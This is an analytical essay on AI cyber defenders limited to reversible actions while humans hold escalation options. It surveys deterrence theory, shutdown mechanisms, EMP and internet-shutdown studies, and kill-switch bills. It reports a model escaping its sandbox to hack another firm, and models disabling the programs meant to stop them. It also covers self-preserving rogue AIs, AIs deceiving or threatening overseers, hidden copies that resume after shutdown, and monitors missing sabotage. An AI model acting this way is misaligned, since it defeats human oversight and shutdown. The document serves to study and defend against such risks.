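# Keeping humans in charge of escalation behind low-impact AI defenders

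## What does it mean for AI to defend while people keep the power to escalate?

A low-impact defender is an AI system that protects computers, networks or infrastructure on behalf of others and may take only small, local and reversible actions. A reserved option is a high-impact response that only people or states may order, such as cutting a region's network links or destroying a data centre. Escalation authority is the recognised power to give such an order. Under this arrangement, AI does the everyday work of defence, and people decide whether to escalate a conflict.

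The arrangement resembles a small military garrison on a border, with a strong ally some distance behind it. The garrison can handle raids. It can't stop an army, but nobody expects it to, because anyone who sends an army would also have to face the ally. It is far from obvious that the same logic holds when the garrison is software, the ally is a group of officials, and the attacker may itself be an AI system.

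### Hospitals, power companies and a national authority

Suppose a country installs AI defenders in its hospitals and power companies. Each defender watches the network traffic and login records of one organisation. It may isolate a machine from the network, revoke credentials (the passwords and digital keys that people and programs use to log in), and patch faulty code that an intruder could exploit. A technician can reverse these actions by reconnecting the machine, issuing new credentials or restoring the old version of the software. For anything larger, the defender must send a request to a national authority and wait for people there to decide.

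This arrangement works well for routine attacks. For example, someone steals a nurse's password one night and starts copying patient files. The AI defender detects a login from an unusual place, revokes the password, isolates two machines and writes a report that an administrator reads the next morning. Nobody at the national authority hears about it. Much of this is close to existing practice. According to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, AI has traditionally helped defenders do more at once and respond to attacks in real time.

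Suppose an intruder breaks into forty hospitals at once through the company that supplies their scheduling software, and also gains a foothold in the regional power grid. The AI defenders can isolate infected machines, but there are so many that isolating them all would close the hospitals, which may be what the attacker wanted. Cutting the supplier's connections nationwide might end the attack, as might disabling the foreign servers that direct it. The defenders are not allowed to do either, so they ask people to decide.

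### Why limit the defender at all?

The simplest reason to leave escalation to people is that an AI defender can make mistakes. If it mistakes a software update for an attack and isolates ten machines, it disrupts a hospital ward for a morning. If it had the power to cut a region's network, the same mistake could leave ambulance dispatchers unable to communicate. Copies of an AI system also tend to share faults, so a mistake at one hospital may be repeated within the hour at every hospital that uses the system.

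Misuse is another reason to limit a defender's powers. Anyone who takes control of a defender, whether a thief with the administrator's keys or an official with a grudge, can use whatever powers it has. If it can do nothing more drastic than isolate machines, the damage they can do with it is limited.

Another risk is misalignment, where an AI system pursues something other than what its operators intend. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes how an OpenAI model escaped a supposedly secure sandbox, a sealed testing environment, and hacked an outside organisation without its handlers' knowledge. The organisation was Hugging Face, which hosts machine-learning models, and the attack took place in July 2026. The model was not working as a defender, but a developer that can lose track of a model under test has reason not to give a similar model the power to switch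 off the national grid.

Attackers who know a defender's limits can plan around them. If the defender can only isolate machines, they will infect the machines that the hospital cannot do without. If each defender sees only one organisation, they will work through a supplier. Thiessen describes an extreme case in *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong. He imagines an AI that guards his home and only waits for attacks. Another AI could cut off the power or burn out the guard's processor with a laser. He argues that to defend the home in earnest, the guard would have to monitor and control a hugely disproportionate part of the world, possibly all of it.

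Thiessen's point is hard to answer as an argument against any guarantee of safety, but householders have never had such a guarantee. They do not control the power station or the street, and they are protected there mostly because people who sabotage power stations expect the state to come after them. Thiessen's point therefore leaves open the possibility that someone else could have the wide reach a defender needs, provided that attackers take them seriously.

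### How deterrence works

To deter people is to discourage them from something they might otherwise do. Theorists of deterrence, who developed most of their ideas during the Cold War, often reduce the attacker's choice to a comparison. Let p be the chance that the attack succeeds and B the benefit if it does. Let q be the chance that the threatened response follows and C what that response would cost the attacker. All four are the attacker's own estimates. The attacker holds back if

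q × C > p × B.

An example with invented numbers shows how limiting the AI changes this. A ransomware gang, criminals who lock up files and demand payment, expects 10 million dollars from a hospital and would lose the equivalent of 50 million if the authorities broke it up. Against an undefended hospital, p is 0.9, so the expected gain is 9 million and the threat deters the gang only if it thinks the chance of a response is above 18%. With an AI defender in place, p drops to 0.3, and a perceived chance above 6% is enough. If the gang then finds a method that the defender is not allowed to counter, p returns to 0.9 and the perceived chance must again exceed 18%. Deterrence is still possible, but it now depends more on the people and less on the software.

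Deterrence by denial means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, which affects p. When the hospital's defender patches a flaw within minutes of its discovery, a thief who depends on that flaw may not bother to try. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to penalize the attacker afterwards, which affects q and C. For example, the national authority might announce that it will hunt down anyone who attacks a hospital and seize their servers and money. Reserved options can be of either kind. Severing the software supplier's connections in the middle of the attack would be a drastic form of denial.

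Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*, a survey of the research on conflict between states, reports that most classic studies find denial inherently more reliable than punishment, because an aggressor can see the forces in its way but can always doubt that a defender will go through with a punishment. If the same is true of software, the arrangement relies on the less reliable kind of deterrence in its hardest cases.

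Sources disagree about how much denial AI can supply. CNAS notes that attackers have long had an advantage because they need to succeed only once, while defenders must secure everything. It expects that new AI systems may widen this advantage, partly because the most capable ones are becoming more expensive to run. In *Deception and Detection* (*International Security*, 2025), Maschmeyer argues that AI favours defenders, because models excel at the pattern recognition that defence depends on but struggle with the creative deception that attack requires. His claim about attack looks weaker after July 2026, when a model got out of its enclosure and into another company's systems without its handlers noticing. His claim about defence may well hold, and better detection would especially help a low-impact defender, since small actions are enough when an intruder has only just arrived.

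Credibility, or q, is how likely the attacker thinks it is that people would carry out a threat. Defense Priorities (2025), a foreign-policy think tank, splits it into capability and will, both as the adversary perceives them, and adds an implicit assurance that the adversary will not suffer if it refrains. The national authority may have every technical means of cutting off a region, but a gang that has watched it refuse to do so twice will still put q close to zero. A foreign government might not draw the same conclusion. Mazarr finds that scholars have mostly given up the idea of one general reputation for toughness, and that leaders tend to ask whether a defender would act in the particular case, given the stakes, although recent dealings with the same adversary can matter.

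Extended deterrence is a threat to respond to an attack on someone else, and states have found it much harder than protecting their own territory. Throughout the Cold War, people asked whether an American president would "sacrifice New York for Paris". Even the North Atlantic Treaty leaves room for doubt. Article 5 obliges each member to take "such action as it deems necessary", a compromise between European governments that wanted a nearly automatic response and a US Congress that wanted to keep its power over war. Mazarr attributes the failures of deterrence in Korea in 1950 and Kuwait in 1990 partly to American unwillingness to show in advance that a response would be automatic.

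Extended deterrence strictly means protecting an ally, as when one country's authority promises to defend another country's hospitals. Here the hospitals are inside the country that defends them, but the incentives are similar. An attacker can foresee that cutting a region's network to save one hospital would harm shops, banks and other hospitals, and that the officials who gave the order would have to justify it to all of them.

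Escalation dominance is the ability to raise a conflict to a level at which the opponent has no good answer. On the bad night, the attacker has it over the defenders, who have no permitted reply to an intrusion through a shared supplier. The national authority is supposed to take it back by having a reply the attacker cannot match, but greater means are not always enough. An article in War on the Rocks, an outlet on military affairs, says that in a conflict over Taiwan, South Korea or Lithuania, rivals of the United States could plausibly judge their own resolve to be decisively stronger and might then make nuclear threats themselves. Similarly, an intruder with a foothold in the grid could answer the authority's threat by threatening a winter blackout, and the authority, though it would have the larger arsenal, might also have more to lose.

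### Three kinds of attacker

A state that uses AI is the kind of attacker this theory was made for. Suppose a foreign intelligence service sets AI agents to work inside the power companies. The agents are fast, but a government decides whether to use them, and that government has an economy, armed forces and leaders who can hear a warning. Military history is a reasonable guide here, although much of it concerns tanks and missiles, which leave little doubt about who sent them.

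Criminal and terrorist groups that use AI are harder to threaten. Police can in principle reach a ransomware gang's money and members, but the gang hides, and it may live under a government that leaves it alone. A terrorist group may want the disruption that a drastic response would bring. If the authority cuts off a region to stop the attack, the group can count the outage as its own work. Protection against such groups probably has to come mostly from denial, so it depends on what the defenders can do within their limits.

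A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside anyone's control and against people's interests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face briefly came close to this, until OpenAI contained them. METR, an organisation that tests frontier AI models, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. They do not resemble the enemies described in strategy textbooks. It is unclear what anyone could have threatened to take from them, or whether they would have recognised a warning as a warning.

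A more capable rogue AI might weigh threats as a government does and still attack. otto.barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a LessWrong post that first appeared on the website of the Existential Risk Observatory, describe an early "blitz" by an AI that is strong at hacking but well short of all-powerful. If it expects its developers to delete it anyway, and is motivated to preserve itself, a small chance of success is better than none. The comparison above can take this in. Let A be what the attacker loses by doing nothing. The condition for holding back becomes

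q × C > p × B + A,

and a large A can swamp any threat that people are able to make. States have been in this position too. Mazarr cites Japan in 1941, whose leaders thought that national ruin was the alternative to war, and he describes aggressors with such strong motives as essentially immune to deterrence. The step from Tokyo in 1941 to an AI system that expects deletion is reasoning by analogy. No experiment or incident has confirmed it.

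### The claim, and two doubts about it

The argument for this arrangement is that keeping people in reserve removes the attacker's advantage, because the limit binds only the AI. An attacker who escalates beyond what the AI may do still faces the people defending the country, who have far greater means and no rule confining them to small steps. Knowing the AI's limit should therefore be of little use, just as knowing the size of a garrison is of little use to an invader who must also face its ally. If this is right, designers can keep the AI weak for safety without inviting attack.

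One doubt is whether people would be willing to use the reserve. It counts only if attackers believe that they would, and drastic options have serious consequences for the people who order them. Cutting off the software supplier nationwide stops the attack, but it also stops scheduling in every hospital that the attacker had left alone. Officials can try to commit themselves in advance, for example by announcing that an attack on more than a certain number of hospitals will bring a certain response. States do similar things with treaties and with "tripwire" troops stationed abroad, who are too few to win but whose loss should bring in a larger force. But commitments that nobody can back out of are politically difficult, and Mazarr judges that they are often more than a defender will accept in peacetime.

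The other doubt is whether people can respond fast enough. Decision latency is the time from the start of an attack until the ordered response takes effect. It includes noticing the attack, working out who is behind it, waking the right people, persuading them and carrying out the order. In the July 2026 case, the first two steps alone took days. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers an attack that ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. If an attacker can complete a gain before the other side can respond, which is called a fait accompli, the reserve can then be used only to punish.

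Speed also rules out a kind of deterrence that states have relied on. Theorists distinguish general deterrence, the standing effort to keep anyone from considering an attack, from immediate deterrence, the urgent effort to stop a particular attack that is about to happen. In the Berlin crises of the Cold War, states had time for immediate deterrence through warnings, messages and offers. If an intrusion takes minutes from the first login to the last encrypted file, there is no time to send a warning, so whatever discourages the attacker has to be in place, and believed, beforehand.

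Almost nobody has studied a low-impact AI defender and a human reserve as a single system, and none of the works named so far tests one. Deterrence scholars have written a great deal about garrisons and allies, but nearly all of it is about states. Specialists in cyber conflict argue over whether AI helps attack or defence, usually without asking what each side is allowed to do. The claim above joins these bodies of work by analogy.

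### A defender that must obey the law

The nearest existing argument concerns legal limits and comes from otto.barten and Martin. They ask whether AI on the human side could stop an equally powerful AI capable of taking control from humanity. They argue that an intent-aligned AI does what the people in charge of it intend. Those people, or their companies, must obey the law and are liable if they do not, so in effect the AI must obey it too. A hostile AI is not constrained in this way. It can copy itself onto any server it can break into, manipulate people, hire helpers with stolen money and gather resources without waiting for anyone's consent.

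The defender also has assets, including lawful access to money and staff, open channels of communication, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. otto.barten and Martin therefore conclude only that if the freedom to break the law outweighs these assets and is decisive under some conditions, attack beats defence under those conditions. They do not show that it outweighs them.

They doubt that loosening the law for defenders would work, though it is the obvious remedy. Permissive rules could endanger citizens or make their lives worse, and legislators would be unlikely to pass them while the public does not understand the danger. An AI that ignored the law would face a backlash that grew with its power. They suggest that, at the extreme, it would have to take over the world to act even slightly outside the rules.

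What the law permits depends on who runs the defender. otto.barten and Martin sort the possibilities by the human institutions that already fight hostile people:

| Legal form | What it may do | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Defend a client's systems against clear attackers | Has few legal options beyond the client's own servers |
| Police | Use wider powers in public service | Acts only once an attacker breaks a law, and only on the state's territory |
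| Army | Act abroad under the law of war | Typically may not act against the state's own citizens; foreign states may see an act of war |
| Security service | Act in secret at home or abroad, possibly outside local law | Discovery may lead to escalation |
| Sovereign | Take any action that the constitution allows | May need a democratic mandate of its own |

In this scheme, the hospital's defender counts as a security company. It may do anything its design allows to the hospital's machines, and almost nothing to anyone else's. The national authority has the powers of the police and, through the government, those of the army and the security service. The arrangement exists to avoid the sovereign form, in which the AI has taken over the functions of the state.

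The table supports only part of the claim about the human reserve. Some institutions may lawfully do what the hospital's defender may not, so a narrow limit on that defender need not limit the whole defence. But the claim also depends on the limit binding only the AI, and the law also limits people. If the intruder's servers are abroad, the police have no powers there, and an order to the army may start a war. Consent matters too. Anyone with the owner's permission may stop a misbehaving AI, but an owner who sees no danger, or who wants the AI to win, will refuse. Then perhaps only the police could act, and only after the AI had broken a law. If an AI gained power by persuasion alone, without committing an offence, the police would have no grounds to act.

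The post is weak evidence for all this, because it argues from premises without data and its estimates of who has the advantage in each field are admittedly speculative. In the comments, Ben Pace objected that much of it read like the output of a language model. otto.barten replied that AI had helped with roughly half of the text and that he and his colleagues vouched for all of it. Seth Herd found the post worth having, but long and vague for the number of ideas in it. He also argued that defences of this kind might hold against AI of about human ability, but would be a stopgap, lasting months or years, against a system that could invent and plan at a truly superhuman level.

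The post also contains the closest example in this literature of how the arrangement would work. In an invented scenario, a logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes its safety tests, then quietly copies itself into neighbouring systems and breaks into the industrial controls of partner warehouses. Automated monitors detect the unusual traffic and unexplained computing and alert a crisis centre. Other AI tools there lay out the options, and human operators cut LogiCore-7 off from the network before it can secure its control. The scenario doesn't include how long the operators took to decide or why LogiCore-7 was slower.

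## Which high-impact options do people hold against a hostile AI?

In the LogiCore-7 scenario, people stopped a hostile AI by cutting one system off from the network. Their other options range from closing a data centre to setting off nuclear weapons in space. No government is publicly known to have used the most drastic ones against an AI system, so the evidence about them comes from engineering, law and accidents with other causes.

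Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sorts the options into three classes by how much disruption they cause. Class 0 covers measures that stay within a single data centre, such as monitoring more closely or isolating particular systems, so a low-impact defender's ordinary work belongs here. Class 1 seriously restricts critical infrastructure, for example by closing cloud regions (groups of data centres that serve one part of the world) or splitting up networks. Class 2 shuts down power or industrial production over wide areas, and Gruetzemacher expects it to interrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people.

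His rule for choosing a class is that the incident should threaten about as much damage as the response would cause. By this rule, the national authority should not cut off a region to save the hospitals until the intrusion could do about as much harm as the cut. He gives no figures for either harm, and officials would have to estimate both during an attack. He also expects a sudden jump in scale, because an AI that has outgrown one data centre has probably made many copies of itself, and closing two or three more buildings is unlikely to stop it.

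### Closing a data centre

The company that runs a data centre can shut it down, and a developer can stop the copies of its model that run on its own servers. Governments have less direct control. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), concludes that if American firms do not act voluntarily, the realistic way to get a shutdown is through the courts.

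Shutting down the data center stops every copy of the attacker inside it, along with other customers' systems, which may include a bank's payments or a hospital's records. This is the mildest of the options reserved for people because the damage is local and they can undo most of it by turning the servers back on.

Colgan and colleagues describe a case where it would be needed. A mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a colocation data centre, where many firms rent space for their own servers. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates credentials that nobody else knows about, so they can't all be revoked, and it feeds the firm false logs. The developer has no control over this copy of its model. Somebody has to close the building, but its operator may be unwilling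 or impossible to reach, and a court order takes time.

The people who could act might also disagree about whether the AI is out of control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could encourage such disagreements by deceiving or threatening the people who would otherwise shut it down. Officials therefore shouldn't assume that a silent developer, a misled operator and a slow decision are unrelated, because an attacker would try to cause them together.

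Closing a data centre works best soon after an AI escapes. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which the system has escaped its operators' control but still depends on computers that people can identify. Once the system has copies elsewhere, closing the original data centre only reduces the number of copies.

### Splitting networks and denying compute

Segmenting a national network means cutting the links between its parts, or between the country and the rest of the world. In the United States this would involve the companies that carry traffic between networks, the exchanges where networks meet, and the operators of data centres. Colgan and colleagues judge that the legal powers to compel them are ill-suited, untested or both. Officials would have to reach many private companies, and the attacker could keep using any route they missed.

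Segmentation stops copies of an AI from spreading or coordinating across the cut, but it doesn't remove the copies on either side. The intruder in the forty hospitals would stay there, cut off from the foreign servers that direct it. That might be enough against a criminal gang, whose software needs instructions, but an AI that can plan for itself would lose less from being cut off.

Cutting network links would also deprive everyone else of whatever depends on them, and this might include the AI defenders. If a defender sends its requests over a severed network, it can't report what the intruder does next or receive an order. No study of segmentation cited here examines this problem, but it follows from the design. A national authority would need separate lines to its defenders before it could safely cut the links.

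Denying compute means taking away the processors that an AI runs on. Cloud companies can close accounts or whole regions, and a government might order them to. This hurts an attacker that needs thousands of specialised chips far more than one that needs only a few. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host a rogue AI are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than the sites that could train one. Gruetzemacher describes a swarm of fairly simple agents that copy themselves across cloud servers and household devices and are hard to eradicate because they are so widespread. Officials could deny compute to such a swarm only by switching off machines that millions of people use.

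Licensed chips could make this option more precise. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, CNAS proposed in 2024 that advanced AI chips should stop working without valid authorisation. Versions of the technology exist, but manufacturers would have to harden it against tampering, and the countries that have advanced chips would need to agree to use it. The scheme would also not cover chips already in use that lack the mechanism.

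### Shutting down much of the internet

The most detailed study of the global options is Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), published by the American research organisation RAND. Vermeer assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world or is about to, and that it is already known to be an imminent and catastrophic danger to humanity and the US government. He looks for responses with global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He excludes local measures, such as segmenting networks or cutting power to data centres. He also excludes attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, so his findings concern whether the options would work, and only indirectly whether they would deter anyone.

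One way to shut down the internet is to attack its routing. Networks use the border gateway protocol to announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks, known as Tier 1 providers, withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control almost all of these providers at the same time, and many are foreign companies. Monitoring systems might also detect the change and reverse it automatically. Controlling only the American providers might be enough to isolate the United States, but that would be closer to segmenting the internet than to shutting it down globally.

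Another target is the domain name system, the directory that turns a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers this the more feasible route. Shutting down the root servers would take effect slowly, though, because many other servers keep copies of the directory, and most lookups would fail only after about a day. A capable AI could store the numerical addresses and carry on, while the people fighting it, who rely on names, would lose their websites and email.

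People could also cut the internet's physical connections. It has more than a thousand exchanges and over 600 undersea cables, counting planned ones, so disconnecting it completely is practically impossible. But traffic is concentrated, and Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt a large majority of it. Satellites, national networks and large companies' private cables would still carry some traffic. Trying to disconnect everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, most of them in countries whose governments would have to agree.

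Each of these methods would damage banking, emergency services, factory controls and military communications, and would only slow or contain the AI. People would still have to organise its eradication without the internet, and the AI may have prepared for the outage.

### Cutting power

A power cut seems harder to evade than a network cut, since no AI can run without electricity. But Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to a rogue AI quickly, and they rank this response last because it is the costliest and least precise. Gruetzemacher warns that a power cut could affect life-support equipment.

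The American government has emergency powers over the grid, but it has used them for purposes other than stopping a hostile AI. *The President and the Power Grid*, an article in the Michigan Law Review, recounts how the Energy Department ordered a Michigan utility in May 2025 to keep its J.H. Campbell power plant open past its planned retirement. In the summer of 2026 the department allowed grid operators to take data centres off the grid during heat waves. Spotlight PA (2026) reports six such authorisations since May for the grid operator PJM Interconnection and one for the Southwest Power Pool, which operates from Montana to Louisiana.

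The heat-wave orders show that officials can take data centres off the grid at short notice to prevent blackouts. But the orders rely on data centres having their own generators, which would also power a rogue AI. In two recent events that Colgan and colleagues cite, backup power kept data centres running after their grid connection failed. To stop the AI, someone would also have to disable the generators or wait until their fuel ran out, and by then the AI might have moved elsewhere.

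Governments could improve this option in advance. Gruetzemacher suggests that all large power stations and distribution systems should have physical shutdown controls that nobody can bypass by hacking, with two people needed to authorise a restart. Such controls would make a shutdown order more likely to work, but a blackout would harm the neighbourhood around the data centre just as much.

### High-altitude electromagnetic pulse

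People could explode a nuclear weapon high above the ground to try to destroy the computers that a rogue AI runs on, or the power lines that supply them, over an area too large to search. The explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that induces voltages in wires and electronic equipment below. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons.

Vermeer concentrates on the fast part of the pulse, which does most of the damage to electronics. It peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre. A one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts (50,000 × 0.01), which can be enough to destroy small components connected to it. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. Equipment differs so much in shielding, wiring and position that Vermeer sees no practical way to predict the damage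 without setting off a weapon.

A larger warhead wouldn't solve the problem, because the field stops growing at around the same peak. A higher explosion reaches more ground, but with a weaker pulse. In Vermeer's estimate, one explosion at a suitable height produces more than 75% of peak strength over roughly 100,000 square kilometres. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million, which gives 80 explosions if none of the areas overlap, and he puts the requirement at 50 to 100. For a global attack he supposes that 10% of the Earth's land needs a strong pulse:

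0.10 × 150 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² = 150 detonations.

The atmosphere also has to recover between explosions, for a period that nobody knows.

Even if there were enough weapons and they damaged enough of the AI's equipment, the attack would have to hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups could recover while people struggled to restore electricity and telephones without spare parts. Other nuclear powers would also have to hold their fire as American missiles headed for space above their territory and the explosions disabled their infrastructure. Vermeer argues that unless governments had coordinated beforehand and believed each other, this would be indistinguishable from a nuclear first strike and could bring a nuclear response, possibly even from partners.

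He concludes that a pulse may not be a viable option. If people know where the important machines are, they can cut the power there with much less risk. Otherwise, they need so many explosions that the response may do more harm than the attack.

### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer's third option is software that fights the rogue AI on the machines it has occupied. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves across computers and waste processing power, leaving less for the rogue AI. A "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete the rogue AI's copies. Both would need to break into computers and keep access to them, and Vermeer describes them as speculative.

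Vermeer sees a conflict between controlling a hunter AI and making it effective. Restrictions that keep it obedient could also make it slower or more predictable than its target. But people could give the hunter whole data centres to work with, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing power from scattered devices. He thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions.

Gruetzemacher is less hopeful. He writes that an effective hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as the AI it is hunting. If he is right, people can't simply order their low-impact defenders to counterattack in an emergency, because the limits that make the defenders safe would also make them poor hunters. The authority would have to remove those limits or keep a separate, high-impact AI in reserve. The reserve would then include both people with drastic tools and an AI with the powers that the designers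 had refused to give the defenders, and people would first deploy that AI at scale during a crisis.

His point is weaker for machines that the defenders already protect. A hospital's defender has the owner's permission and administrator access, so it can remove an intruder's program without breaking in. A hunter needs its freedom mainly on computers whose owners are unknown, abroad or unwilling to help. A country that put defenders on more of its machines would leave fewer for a hunter to cover, but it couldn't protect machines in the rest of the world this way.

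Vermeer concludes that neither the pulse, the internet shutdown nor the AI tools are likely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, though he finds the AI tools the most promising of the three. He also considers using them in layers, with AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and a pulse only as a last resort, but thinks even this might fail. His study is a preliminary analysis on paper, and its conclusion depends on requiring one country to act alone and immediately. He expects that governments that had planned together before a crisis would have better options, including quick local and national responses.

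### Why restoring services too early brings back the danger

Containment stops an AI from spreading or acting, but may leave it intact. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment from threat neutralisation, which means making sure the AI can't resume once people restore networks and power. If they restore services before finishing this step, he argues, they return to roughly the situation before the shutdown. Ordinary cybersecurity teams follow a similar order, removing an intruder before reconnecting a machine.

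His example is an AI that hides pieces of itself on thousands of household devices before a shutdown and leaves behind a small program that reads the news. When reports suggest that officials are lifting the restrictions, the program reassembles the AI, which now also has information about how people tried to stop it. This is a thought experiment, and the reassembled AI might run very slowly. But even with a less inventive opponent, officials would find it harder to prove that every copy is gone than to notice that an AI has become active again.

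The disruption from a reserved option depends on how long people must maintain it. Hospitals might manage for a day without their scheduling supplier, but searching every connected device could take weeks. Gruetzemacher says that leaving the networks off and replacing the equipment would almost certainly work, but doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage was already close to existential. An attacker can estimate how long people could keep an option in place, and wait until they stop. The expected disruption also affects whether the attacker believes that people would give the order.

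### Sabotaging a state's AI project

When the hostile AI belongs to a foreign government, the hardware is easier to find, but attacking it could start a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will sabotage a rival's project to build AI powerful enough to dominate them, and calls the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction.

They describe a ladder of increasingly severe attacks. A state starts with espionage to find out what its rival is building and where. It then moves to covert sabotage, in which insiders might tamper with training data or with a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or hackers might spoil a training run so that the finished model performs badly. If that doesn't work, the state can attack more openly, for example by hacking a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. The next step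 is to physically destroy data centres, which they think will probably be unnecessary, and the last is to threaten things that have nothing to do with AI. Intelligence services and armed forces would carry out these attacks on their governments' orders.

Covert sabotage does little harm to bystanders, but it may fail without the saboteur knowing, especially if the rival keeps backups and checks its results. Bombing a data centre more reliably damages the building, but it also kills people, and copies of the model may remain elsewhere.

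A serious objection is that the ladder has no reliable stopping point. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) counts preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build AGI, which is AI at least as capable as the best people in every kind of thinking. If governments believe that the first country to build AGI could dominate the others, they have a reason to go to war to stop it, particularly when that country can't credibly promise to hold back. The fear that justifies spoiling a training run can also justify bombing the data centre when the rival starts again. A government under attack may not be able to tell whether the bombing is the end of the campaign or the start of a larger one.

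Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum direct this argument against racing, and they include carefully designed deterrence among the alternatives. They also question whether winning the race would let a country dominate the others. If it wouldn't, a state that escalated would risk war to prevent something that was never going to happen. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang can reply that rivals will act on their fears, whether or not those fears are correct. That reply supports their prediction that states will sabotage each other, but it also means the danger of war is greater.

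### What existed by late 2026

AI companies have mostly built mechanisms for stopping their own systems. Axios reports that OpenAI set up an AI monitor after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to dangerous activity. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company aims to eventually make shutdowns fully automatic for severe incidents, which would take the decision away from people.

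A quick shutdown procedure is of little use if nobody notices the attack. Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether monitors can detect sabotage. It tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. The monitors missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only 8 in all ten. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

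MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch. It lets an operator stop a single agent or every agent in a company's account, and blocks the credentials they use. The switch might not block credentials that operators don't know about, such as those the agent made for itself in the Brown University scenario. Some models have also altered or disabled the program that was about to stop them so that they could finish their tasks, in experiments described in *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság.

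The American government has already caused one large AI shutdown indirectly. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at scale, so the order amounted to a global shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. He argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent rules about when to use it. The case shows that officials can quickly close a service if its owner obeys. It is little evidence that they could stop an AI that has copied itself onto other people's computers, because an order to the developer would not reach those copies.

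The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). According to FindLaw, the triggers include ten or more deaths, more than $100 million in damage, and an AI's attempts to hide its abilities or evade a shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

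The bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it also excludes incidents during structured testing and models that a company does not offer to others. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill appeared, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so on a plain reading the power would not have covered it. The power might not cover the mid-sized firm in the Brown scenario either.

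A rival proposal from Senator John Kennedy, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a shutdown mechanism but leave it mainly in the developers' hands. Világgazdaság points out that the other proposal would give the government great power over private companies, while Kennedy's would leave the final safeguard with companies that are competing to build stronger models. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act on 16 September.

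California officials published their own plan in November. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an article in an Emirati newspaper, reports that the state could issue binding shutdown orders when a company failed to contain a grave danger. The orders would stay in force while the company appealed. Companies would have to prepare shutdown procedures with their cloud providers, and independent experts would test them regularly. The officials accept that models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable, and that a complete shutdown should be a last resort. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reports that as of 23 November neither California's recommendations nor the federal proposals it discusses had become law.

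Colgan and colleagues object that such proposals settle who should decide on a shutdown but neglect how to carry it out. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, think that even who should decide is dangerously unclear, as are what a switch would turn off and when officials could justify using it. California's plan for regular tests partly answers Colgan and colleagues' objection, at least for companies the state can regulate.

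Some people oppose building the switches at all. *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion article in CyberScoop, argues that compulsory switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption chip that would have given the American government a way to read protected messages. An intruder can try to steal or trigger a switch meant for officials. Even a justified shutdown could do harm. A security executive told ITPro that businesses that rely on a model could find their work disrupted overnight. If the hospitals' AI defenders run on the same model as the intruder, an order to shut that model down everywhere would disable the defenders, while any copy that the intruder had already moved to a stolen server would keep running.

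## Which attacks fall between what the AI may do and what people would act on?

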